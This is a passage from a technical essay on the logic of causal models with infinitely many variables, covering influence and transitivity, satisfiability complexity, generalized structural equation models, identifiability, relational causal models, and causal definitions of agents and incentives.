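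X ⇝ Y ∧ [X]Y ∧ [¬X]Y

Suppose that X influences Y, but Y is 1 whether X is set to 0 or 1. This is impossible if X and Y are the only variables, since there is nothing else to intervene on. It is possible with a third variable Z. Let Z be 0, and let Y be 1 when Z is 0 and equal X when Z is 1. Setting X alone leaves Z at 0 and Y at 1, but if Z is also set to 1, Y changes with X. Halpern's result that unmentioned variables don't affect satisfiability therefore fails once the language includes a symbol for influence, because that symbol's meaning depends on variables outside the formula.

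AX⁺ is sound and complete for this larger language (Theorem 3). To prove this, Ibeling and Icard first build a model as for Theorem 2, choosing an order that also respects every statement X ⇝ Y in Γ. Then, for each pair of variables in the formula, they add such a switch, with the constant value 0. While all the switches are off, the old equations apply, so the conditionals in the formula keep their truth values. If only the switch for X and Y is on, and Γ contains X ⇝ Y, then Y copies X. Under any other setting of the switches, Y is 0.

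The last clause prevents unwanted influences. Suppose Γ contains X ⇝ Y, Y ⇝ Z and the negation of X ⇝ Z. If both copying mechanisms could be on at once, X would influence Z through Y. But turning on two switches sets all the variables with equations of this kind to 0, and turning on only the switch for Y and Z sets Y to 0 unless an intervention fixes it. In either case, X cannot influence Z.

### When influence is transitive

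As that construction suggests, X can influence Y and Y can influence Z without X influencing Z. An airlock illustrates this (the example is not from the paper). Let X mean that someone is waiting outside, and let D be 1 when the outer door is open and 0 when the inner door is open. Someone is in the chamber if Y = X ∧ D is true, and someone gets inside if Z = Y ∧ ¬D is true. X changes Y when the outer door is open, and putting someone in the chamber changes Z when the inner door is open. But X never changes Z, because nobody can get inside from the chamber when D is 1, nobody can enter the chamber from outside when D is 0, and X has no effect on Y or Z once Y is fixed.

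A real airlock works because its doors open at different times. A local model, a computable SEM in which each variable depends only on variables exactly one time step earlier, has to represent this timing. X and D are at time 0, Y is at time 1 and Z is at time 2, so Z cannot depend directly on D. It needs a copy of D, called D′, at time 1. One can then set D = 1 and D′ = 0, which opens the outer door first and then the inner one, and Z takes the value of X.

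The same reasoning shows that in every local model with two-valued variables, an influence that spans several steps always passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose changing X changes Z, at least two steps later. The procedure for Z reads finitely many variables from the step before Z. If we switch those that differ between the two solutions from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, Z changes at some point. The variable switched at that point influences Z and is influenced by X. Repeating this argument gives a chain of one-step influences from X to Z.

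Conversely, if a chain of one-step influences connects two variables, the first influences the last. For each link, we can hold the other variables at the earlier time fixed at values for which changing the link's first variable changes its second. These settings apply at different times, so they don't conflict, and changing the first variable in the chain changes the last. Joining two chains end to end gives another chain, so influence is transitive.

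Theorem 4 states that AX⁺ with the axiom Trans, (X ⇝ Y ∧ Y ⇝ Z) → X ⇝ Z, is sound and complete for local models. The proof replaces long-range dependencies with chains of copies and gives each variable its own switches one step earlier. Adding the copies preserves the truth values of conditionals but can change those of influence statements, contrary to Ibeling and Icard's remark in the 2019 text that every formula keeps its truth value. In the airlock example, X influences Z only once D has a copy. The theorem still holds, because Trans already puts every influence that arises in this way into Γ.

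Two-valued variables are essential here. Ibeling and Icard say that they assume two values for simplicity and not out of necessity, and for conditionals alone this is correct. Their 2020 paper extends that logic to any finite number of values with one more axiom, which gives each variable exactly one of its values. For Theorem 4 the assumption is necessary, as a small example of a kind not considered in the paper shows. Let X, Y and Z take the values 0, 1 and 2 at times 0, 1 and 2:

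- Y is 1 if X is 1, and otherwise 0.
- Z is 1 if Y is 2, and otherwise 0.

The model is local. X influences Y, and Y influences Z, because fixing Y at 2 instead of 0 changes Z from 0 to 1. But changing X can only move Y between 0 and 1, and Z is 0 in both cases, so X does not influence Z. This can't happen with only two values, because any change in Y would change Z.

In the 2020 paper, Ibeling and Icard say the result shows that transitivity characterizes exactly the local models. This claim needs two values, and it is also too strong as a description of individual models. Influence is transitive in the lawn model, since rain influences the sprinkler, the sprinkler influences the grass, and rain influences the grass. But the model isn't local, because the grass depends on both rain and the sprinkler, and no time map can put both exactly one step before it. Theorem 4 is about which formulas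 hold in all local models, and a local model with a copy of R satisfies the same formulas about R, S and W as the lawn model.

### Few variables, long equations

The two versions of the paper differ on complexity. In the 2019 version, Ibeling and Icard claimed that satisfiability is NP-complete for all three systems. Their proof sketch uses the models built for Theorems 2, 3 and 4 as certificates, meaning proposed solutions that can be checked quickly. For a formula of length n, these models need on the order of n, n² and n³ variables, respectively.

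But a model with few variables can still have a long description. The equation for a two-valued variable that depends on 30 others has a table with more than a billion rows, and each further variable doubles that number. Halpern pointed out this problem in 2000 and avoided it by guessing only an ordering of the variables and the solutions for the interventions that the formula mentions, rather than the full equations.

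The 2021 revision uses a certificate of the same kind. It claims NP-completeness only for conditionals without influence, and proves it. Take a formula about the lawn:

(¬R ∧ S ∧ W) ∧ [¬S]¬W ∧ [R](¬S ∧ W)

The certificate consists of the order R, S, W and a table of solutions:

| Intervention | R | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S = 0 | 0 | 0 (fixed) | 0 |
| R = 1 | 1 (fixed) | 0 | 1 |

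To check the table, one first confirms that it respects the interventions and makes the formula true, then looks down each column for conflicts. If two rows leave a variable free and agree on all the variables before it, they must also agree on that variable, because its equation gets the same inputs in both. This table has no conflicts. It doesn't determine the value of W when R and S are both 1, but any value will do.

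If the formula also contained [R ∧ ¬S]¬W, the table would need a fourth row with R at 1, S at 0 and W at 0. That row would conflict with the third, where the same inputs give W the value 1. No other order would help, because the enlarged formula violates composition. The table has at most n rows and n columns, so checking takes polynomial time. Ibeling and Icard had written out the procedure in 2020 for variables with more values, treating all values a formula does not mention as a single value.

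This method fails when formulas can include statements about influence. One can handle a positive statement X ⇝ Y on its own by adding a switch. But a denial of influence concerns every intervention, and the table covers only those in the formula. One can no longer complete the equations arbitrarily, because a careless choice might create the forbidden influence, perhaps through several other variables. The problem is still decidable, since Theorems 3 and 4 limit the number of variables and one can try every model of that size. It is NP-hard because the larger language includes the smaller one. Whether it is in NP appears to be open.

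Later work on complexity has concentrated on probabilities. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) studies formulas about the probabilities of intervention outcomes when the causal graph must meet given requirements. Prescribing a complete order of the variables does not change the complexity, because a formula can enforce the order itself with an extra variable C. When C is 1, each variable takes the value of the one before it, much as the switches work in Theorem 3. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) shows that deciding whether linear inequalities between such probabilities can be satisfied remains NP-complete even if all variables have two values and the formula links them only in separate pairs. Neither result settles the 2019 question, in which ⇝ covers influences that can be detected only with variables the formula does not mention.

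### Checking a given model

Checking a formula in a given model is a separate problem from satisfiability, and here conditionals and influence come apart completely. To check [α]β in a computable SEM, one computes the variables in β under α, and the procedure always halts. For influence, no general method exists. Let P be any program, let N be a whole number and X a two-valued variable, both at time 0, and let Y at time 1 have this equation:

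Y = X if P halts within N steps, and otherwise Y = 0.

This equation is computable, since it only requires running P for N steps. If P halts after a million steps, fixing N at a million makes Y copy X. If P never halts, Y is 0 whatever N and X are. So X influences Y exactly when P halts, and a general test for influence would solve the halting problem. One can confirm an influence by trying finite interventions until one reveals it, but no procedure can always confirm that there is none. The formula X ⇝ Y is still trivially satisfiable, for instance by Y = X.

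The example depends on N having infinitely many possible values. Apart from contrived procedures that can run forever on uncomputable tapes, an equation over two-valued variables reads only a fixed finite set of them, which one can work out in advance. One can then trace Y back to a finite set of earlier variables and test every intervention on them.

Neither language can yet express the questions that motivated the paper. The supposition "if there were more than 100 aircraft" covers infinitely many values of N, while α fixes each variable at one value. A modeller can represent "at least one" with a variable such as M in the radar model, and then ask about [N=105]M. But this requires adding a variable for each new question, which is close to the practice that the infinite list of variables was meant to end.

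Ibeling and Icard acknowledge the gap, noting that ⇝ already involves one quantifier, over the infinite space of interventions, and that systems with explicit quantifiers "ought to be understood". Halpern had also concluded in 2000 that general causal reasoning needs a richer language with some first-order features.

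## Later models with infinitely many variables, and the study of agents, 2020 to 2026

Electrical circuits, animal populations and chemical reactions change continuously, so they do not fit Ibeling and Icard's time map. In 2021, Peters and Halpern proposed a model for these systems that does not use structural equations.

### Outcomes without equations

Their generalized structural equation model (GSEM) consists of a set of variables, a list of allowed interventions, and a function that takes an allowed intervention and external conditions, such as starting values, and returns a set of outcomes. An outcome assigns a value to every variable. The set can contain one outcome, many or none. The only requirement is that each outcome gives the intervened variables the values set by the intervention. Every SEM corresponds to a GSEM, since one can solve its equations under each intervention and record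 the solutions.

One of their examples is a circuit with a voltage source, a capacitor and an inductor. At every moment, the model has one variable for the charge Q and another for the current K. With their numbers, Q changes at the rate K, and K changes at the rate 1 − Q/4. Both start at 0, and the capacitor breaks if the charge exceeds 6. The outcomes of an intervention are the curves that agree with it and obey the two rates wherever nobody has intervened. To find them, one splits time into intervals at the moments when an intervention starts or ends, then solves the differential equations on each interval in turn.

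| Intervention | Charge afterwards | Does the capacitor break? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Swings between 0 and 8 | Yes, just after time 4 |
| Q = 0 at time 4 | Drops to 0, then climbs to about 9.4 | Yes, later |
| K = 0 from time 3 to time 4 | Stays within 0.3 of 4 | No |
| K = 0 at time 4 only | Swings between about 2.3 and 5.7 | No |

The last two rows matter in deciding what saved the capacitor. Halpern and Pearl had defined "actual cause" for SEMs using only interventions and their outcomes, so the definition carries over to GSEMs almost unchanged. Under this definition, something is a cause only if no smaller part of it would have been enough, so Peters and Halpern count the single instant of zero current as a cause, but not the longer interruption.

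This example still uses equations. In a first version of the conditions, the differential equations apply only while nobody is intervening, so holding the current at zero would leave the charge almost unconstrained during the intervention. Peters and Halpern add a condition under which holding a variable constant removes only that variable's own differential equation, just as intervening on a variable in an SEM removes only its structural equation.

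GSEMs can also describe some finite situations that SEMs cannot. Suzy plays a game with two shells, and shell 1 hides a dollar. She flips one shell and the house flips the other, so both always end up flipped, but she wins only if she flipped shell 1 herself. Let S₁ and S₂ record whether each shell is flipped, let Z record whether she wins, and allow only the interventions S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 1. The first intervention gives S₁ = S₂ = 1 and Z = 1, and the second gives S₁ = S₂ = 1 and Z = 0. No SEM with these three variables can match this, because the equation for Z would get the same inputs in both cases.

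An obvious reply is to add a variable for Suzy's choice. Peters and Halpern agree that this works but find the variable redundant, since the intervention already describes her choice. Adding the variable seems better if the aim is to explain why she wins, because her choice makes the difference. The example also relies on allowing only a few interventions. If one could flip both shells at once, composition would require Z to be both 1 and 0.

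Peters and Halpern cite the 2019 paper and say that their examples of what GSEMs can represent and SEMs cannot apply to its models too. This is true of the computable SEMs and the programs equivalent to them. But a program that isn't functional can simulate the shell game (a point that appears in neither paper). It finds the square that already holds a 1, fills in the other shell, and writes Z accordingly. Ibeling and Icard excluded such programs because they react to the intervention itself and not just to the values of variables.

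The drawback of this greater generality is that, in general, no causal graph describes a GSEM, so one can't use the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions from data using a graph. Peters and Halpern accept this limitation so that their framework can also cover systems that mix continuous and discrete change, and the rule-based models of molecular biology.

### Which axioms survive

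In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, Halpern and Peters (2022) worked out the logic of these models. They do not cite Ibeling and Icard, whose logic overlaps a good deal with theirs.

Only a few principles hold in every GSEM: propositional reasoning (including reasoning about the results of a single intervention), effectiveness, and the rule that each variable has exactly one value. This is close to the weak logic that Ibeling and Icard found for arbitrary programs in 2018, and for a similar reason, since the outcomes of one intervention need not be related to those of another.

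Each further principle then corresponds to a property that a modeller may want:

- Composition corresponds to coherence. If an outcome of an intervention already gives some finite set of variables certain values, it remains an outcome when one fixes them at those values as well.
- A strengthened form of recursiveness corresponds to acyclicity.
- Two separate axioms state that every intervention has at least one outcome, and that it has at most one.

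Halpern and Peters proved completeness for every combination of these. Their axiom systems omit two older axioms because neither can be stated finitely when there are infinitely many variables. One is the general form of reversibility, which lists every variable in the model, and the other concerns interventions that fix all variables but one.

Recursiveness needs strengthening because an intervention can have several outcomes. Suppose A, B and C are two-valued variables. Setting C to 0 leaves two outcomes, one with A and B both 0 and one with both 1. Setting C to 1 leaves the two outcomes in which A and B differ. In either case A can be 0 or 1, and so can B, so C appears to influence neither, but it does change which pairs of values are possible. Interventions on A and B work the same way, so whichever variable is last in the order affects the two before it. The new axiom therefore concerns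 the joint values of several variables. This problem cannot arise when outcomes are unique, as in the 2019 models, because two different outcomes differ at some particular variable.

If X has infinitely many possible values, there is also the difficulty that "X has some value" would need an infinite "or". Halpern and Peters replace it with a rule of inference. To show that something cannot happen after an intervention, it is enough to rule it out for every value of X that the formula mentions and for one value that it doesn't. The rule works because the values not mentioned in a formula built from "X = x" are interchangeable. As they point out, it fails once the language includes "greater than". For example, X > 2 rules out both 1 and 2, but that doesn't make X > 2 impossible. They expect that the rule can be extended to orderings but don't extend it themselves, so their system does not yet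 cover "more than 100 aircraft" either.

Their language also has names for only countably many variables and values, and its interventions can fix only named variables. It can express setting the current to zero at a single instant, but not opening the circuit for a whole unit of time, because that fixes uncountably many variables. The modeller could instead add a variable for the switch.

Even with countably many variables, two very different GSEMs can satisfy the same formulas. Halpern and Peters describe two models with infinitely many two-valued variables, where the empty intervention is the only one allowed. The outcomes of the first model are all assignments with finitely many 0s, and the outcomes of the second are all assignments with finitely many 1s. The models have no outcome in common, but they satisfy the same formulas because each formula contains only finitely many variables,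 and every assignment of values to those variables occurs in some outcome of each model.

### The endless chain as a GSEM

No 2019 model satisfies the whole set of assumptions in which every Xᵢ₊₁ controls Xᵢ, because no time map fits it. The following construction, which is in neither pair's papers, gives an acyclic GSEM that does.

In this example, X₂ is earlier than X₁, X₃ is earlier than X₂, and so on, and all interventions are allowed. Each variable that an intervention fixes takes its assigned value. Every other variable copies the nearest earlier fixed variable, or is 0 if there is none. For example, fixing X₅ at 1 and X₃ at 0 makes X₄ equal 1, while X₁, X₂ and everything from X₆ onwards are 0.

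Fixing Xᵢ₊₁ alone makes Xᵢ copy it, so all the assumptions hold. Each intervention has exactly one outcome. Changing a variable affects only later ones, so the model is acyclic under Halpern and Peters's definition, which requires a total order but not a first member. Composition also holds, because when a variable is fixed at the value it was already copying, the variables after it copy the same value from a nearer variable. The model therefore satisfies every principle of AX, and only the time map excludes it.

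In their completeness proof, Halpern and Peters describe the order they construct for acyclic models as well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. That description cannot be right in general, because these assumptions force such a sequence to exist. The error is harmless when variables are two-valued and outcomes are unique, because the proof then needs only one variable at which two outcomes differ.

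No program computes this GSEM. Without an intervention, a program would have to write 0 for X₁ after reading finitely many squares. Fixing a variable beyond those squares at 1 would leave that part of the run unchanged, so the program would still write 0, but X₁ should then be 1 in the GSEM. The default value 0 is also a stipulation, because the equations Xᵢ = Xᵢ₊₁ leave it open. Replacing it with 1 gives another GSEM that fits the assumptions equally well. Such models can be consistent descriptions of what interventions do even when no step-by-step process could produce them, so whether to admit them depends on their use.

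### Probability and the reach of experiments

Ibeling and Icard instead kept the equations. Their 2020 paper also gives three languages for probabilities. The first describes only what one observes, the second also describes the results of interventions, and the third describes counterfactuals, which combine several interventions on the same case. The paper gives complete axioms for each language and shows that an algorithm can decide satisfiability using memory polynomial in the length of the formula.

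They also show by example that each language can express more than the one before. Their example for the third language uses two models, which can be described in terms of patients. In both models, a randomly chosen half of the patients get a treatment, and a third of patients recover if treated and two thirds if untreated.

| | First third of patients | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
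| Model 1 | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated | Recover only if untreated |
| Model 2 | Recover either way | Recover only if untreated | Recover neither way |

In model 1 the treatment helps a third of the patients, and in model 2 it helps nobody. No experiment can distinguish the models, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) showed how common this is for models with finitely or infinitely many variables. In the infinite case, they assume that each variable has finitely many direct causes among the others, which excludes the variable for a missed aircraft in the radar model. They also assume that every complete history has probability zero.

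Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests has a limited chance of accepting it when it is false and, when it is true, becomes certain to accept it as the data grow. Experimental results settle every counterfactual in some cases, such as a finite deterministic model. But the set of such cases is meager, meaning topologically small, and contains no verifiable hypothesis. So no assumption strong enough to license all counterfactual inferences from experiments is verifiable, even with samples from every conceivable experiment.

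The proof needs only a tiny change to a model. If half the patients recover with or without the treatment and the other half never recover, one can change the same small number of patients in each half, so that the treatment helps as many of them as it harms, without altering the result of any experiment. Knowing the order of the variables in time does not help. A program for the radar scene can still give a probability that five more aircraft would have led to a near miss, given the observed blips, but part of that answer may depend on how somebody wrote the program rather than on the data.

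### Objects and relations that vary

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) show in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that learning raises a problem even before counterfactuals are considered. Their models have one mechanism for each attribute of each type of object, shared by all objects of that type, rather than an infinite list of variables. Listing the objects in a scene and their relations turns these mechanisms into an ordinary finite SEM.

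In their traffic example, a car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" or any pedestrian in its path is crossing, except that with probability 0.2 it does the opposite. Suppose that in all the data, at most one signal controls each car. A rival mechanism that replaces "any signal shows walk" with "an odd number of signals show walk" agrees with the original on all these scenes. But if two signals control a car, both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the car brakes with probability 0.8 under the original mechanism and 0.2 under the rival.

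Ejaz and Bareinboim prove the general result that, without further assumptions, data from some scenes never determine even what one would observe in an unseen scene. They also prove that if some type of object or relation has at least two observed attributes, full observational data on a scene do not determine all the effects of interventions in it. The first result also applies to the radar, though this example is not theirs. Records from nights with up to 60 aircraft fit both a radar that can track 100 and one that has no limit, so they cannot show whether the radar would miss any of 105 aircraft.

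The missing assumptions come from a relational causal graph, which specifies which attributes of which related objects matter. If no hidden common cause affects a car's braking, one can transfer the probability that it brakes, given its surroundings, from a car in another scene whose surroundings cover the same possibilities. The graph may also specify how the effects of several objects combine. If it specifies that only the presence of at least one "walk" signal matters, data on cars with one signal are enough for a car with two. They are enough only because this assumption rules out the odd-number mechanism in advance.

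Hidden common causes make identification harder. If ordinary causal theory cannot identify how one attribute of an object affects another attribute of the same object, data on many interacting objects do not make the effect identifiable. Effects between different objects may still be identifiable.

For practical use, Ejaz and Bareinboim train neural networks structured like the graph. They fit the networks to the data twice, once to minimize the answer to a causal question and once to maximize it. If the two answers match, the data and the graph determine the answer. Their proof assumes that variables take finitely many values, that a limited number of related objects can affect each variable, and that different objects share no hidden common causes.

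They tested the networks on simulated traffic, with 10,000 samples per scene and no information about how signals combine. Where the answer was identifiable according to the theory, the networks' error was often around a hundredth that of simpler methods. A network trained on cars with at most one signal did poorly on a car with two, as predicted, and adding data from a second scene fixed this.

Unlike the 2019 models, these models treat the number of objects as given. One can compare a scene of 40 aircraft with one of 45, but the number is not a variable that one can infer from blips or change by intervention. The definitions also do not link the chance events of one scene to those of another, so "Had there been five more aircraft last night" has no direct translation.

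### What a theory of agents could use

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* defines no agent, goal or incentive. It mentions planning as one reason to study causal reasoning. It also cites *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (2014), which is about decisions under partial observation with unknown objects, but only as an example of modelling such domains.

Other researchers have given causal definitions of these notions. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives* (2021), use diagrams that mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, which measure how good a result is for the agent. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if the agent can affect its utility through that variable. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The points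 below about combining such definitions with the 2019 results are inferences that these papers do not establish.

Kenton's criterion is a counterfactual test, and simple versions of it can be stated as conditionals about a program. Suppose that two aircraft are on a collision course. Let E be 1 if pilots obey warnings, and D be 1 if a controller program sends one. One controller predicts what a warning would achieve and sends it only if it would help. Another sends a warning whenever two aircraft are close. If pilots obey, both controllers send a warning. But [E=0]D=0, which says that no warning would be sent if pilots didn't obey, is true only of the first controller, so only the first adapts to what its actions can achieve. By the 2019 equivalence theorem, a program in the right class and its equations give the same answer. The test assumes that the controller can learn the value of E.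 A planner that still assumed that pilots obey when E=0 would fail it.

Here, the condition that programs be functional rules out a controller that reacts to the mere fact of an intervention. If a controller does react this way, results obtained by intervention may not describe its ordinary behaviour.

With infinitely many variables, a model can also represent an agent that acts for an unlimited number of steps and deals with an unknown number of objects. Total utility over an endless run is harder to compute. The well-orders used in 2020 can place total utility after all the steps, but a procedure that halts after reading finitely many values can in general only approximate an infinite sum.

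An incentive involves a decision influencing some variable and that variable influencing utility. In the 2019 models, the decision may still not influence utility, as the airlock example showed. In local models with two-valued variables, it must. Even there, the relation ⇝ means only that one variable influences another under some intervention, perhaps a far-fetched one, whereas an incentive depends on what would benefit the agent in its actual situation.

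The halting example also matters here because a search can confirm that a controller's decision responds to some variable, but no general procedure can confirm that it never does. Ibeling and Icard say only that checking influence in particular models may be undecidable. Someone who wants assurance that a program has no incentive to interfere with something needs to confirm the absence of a response. Restricted classes of programs, such as those with finitely many two-valued variables, avoid the problem.

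A theory of agents would also need notions that the 2019 language lacks. Every variable in an SEM already has an equation, so there is no place for a decision, which is a variable whose rule is still open. The language also has no way to mark one result as better than another. The 2020 language for interventions supplies part of this. If U is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ℙ stands for probability, then ℙ([D=1]U=1) ≥ ℙ([D=0]U=1) states that sending the warning is at least as good as not sending it. Formulas like this can compare any finite list of actions, but the language would need quantifiers to state that a policy is the best of infinitely many, or that an agent would protect every aircraft however many there are.
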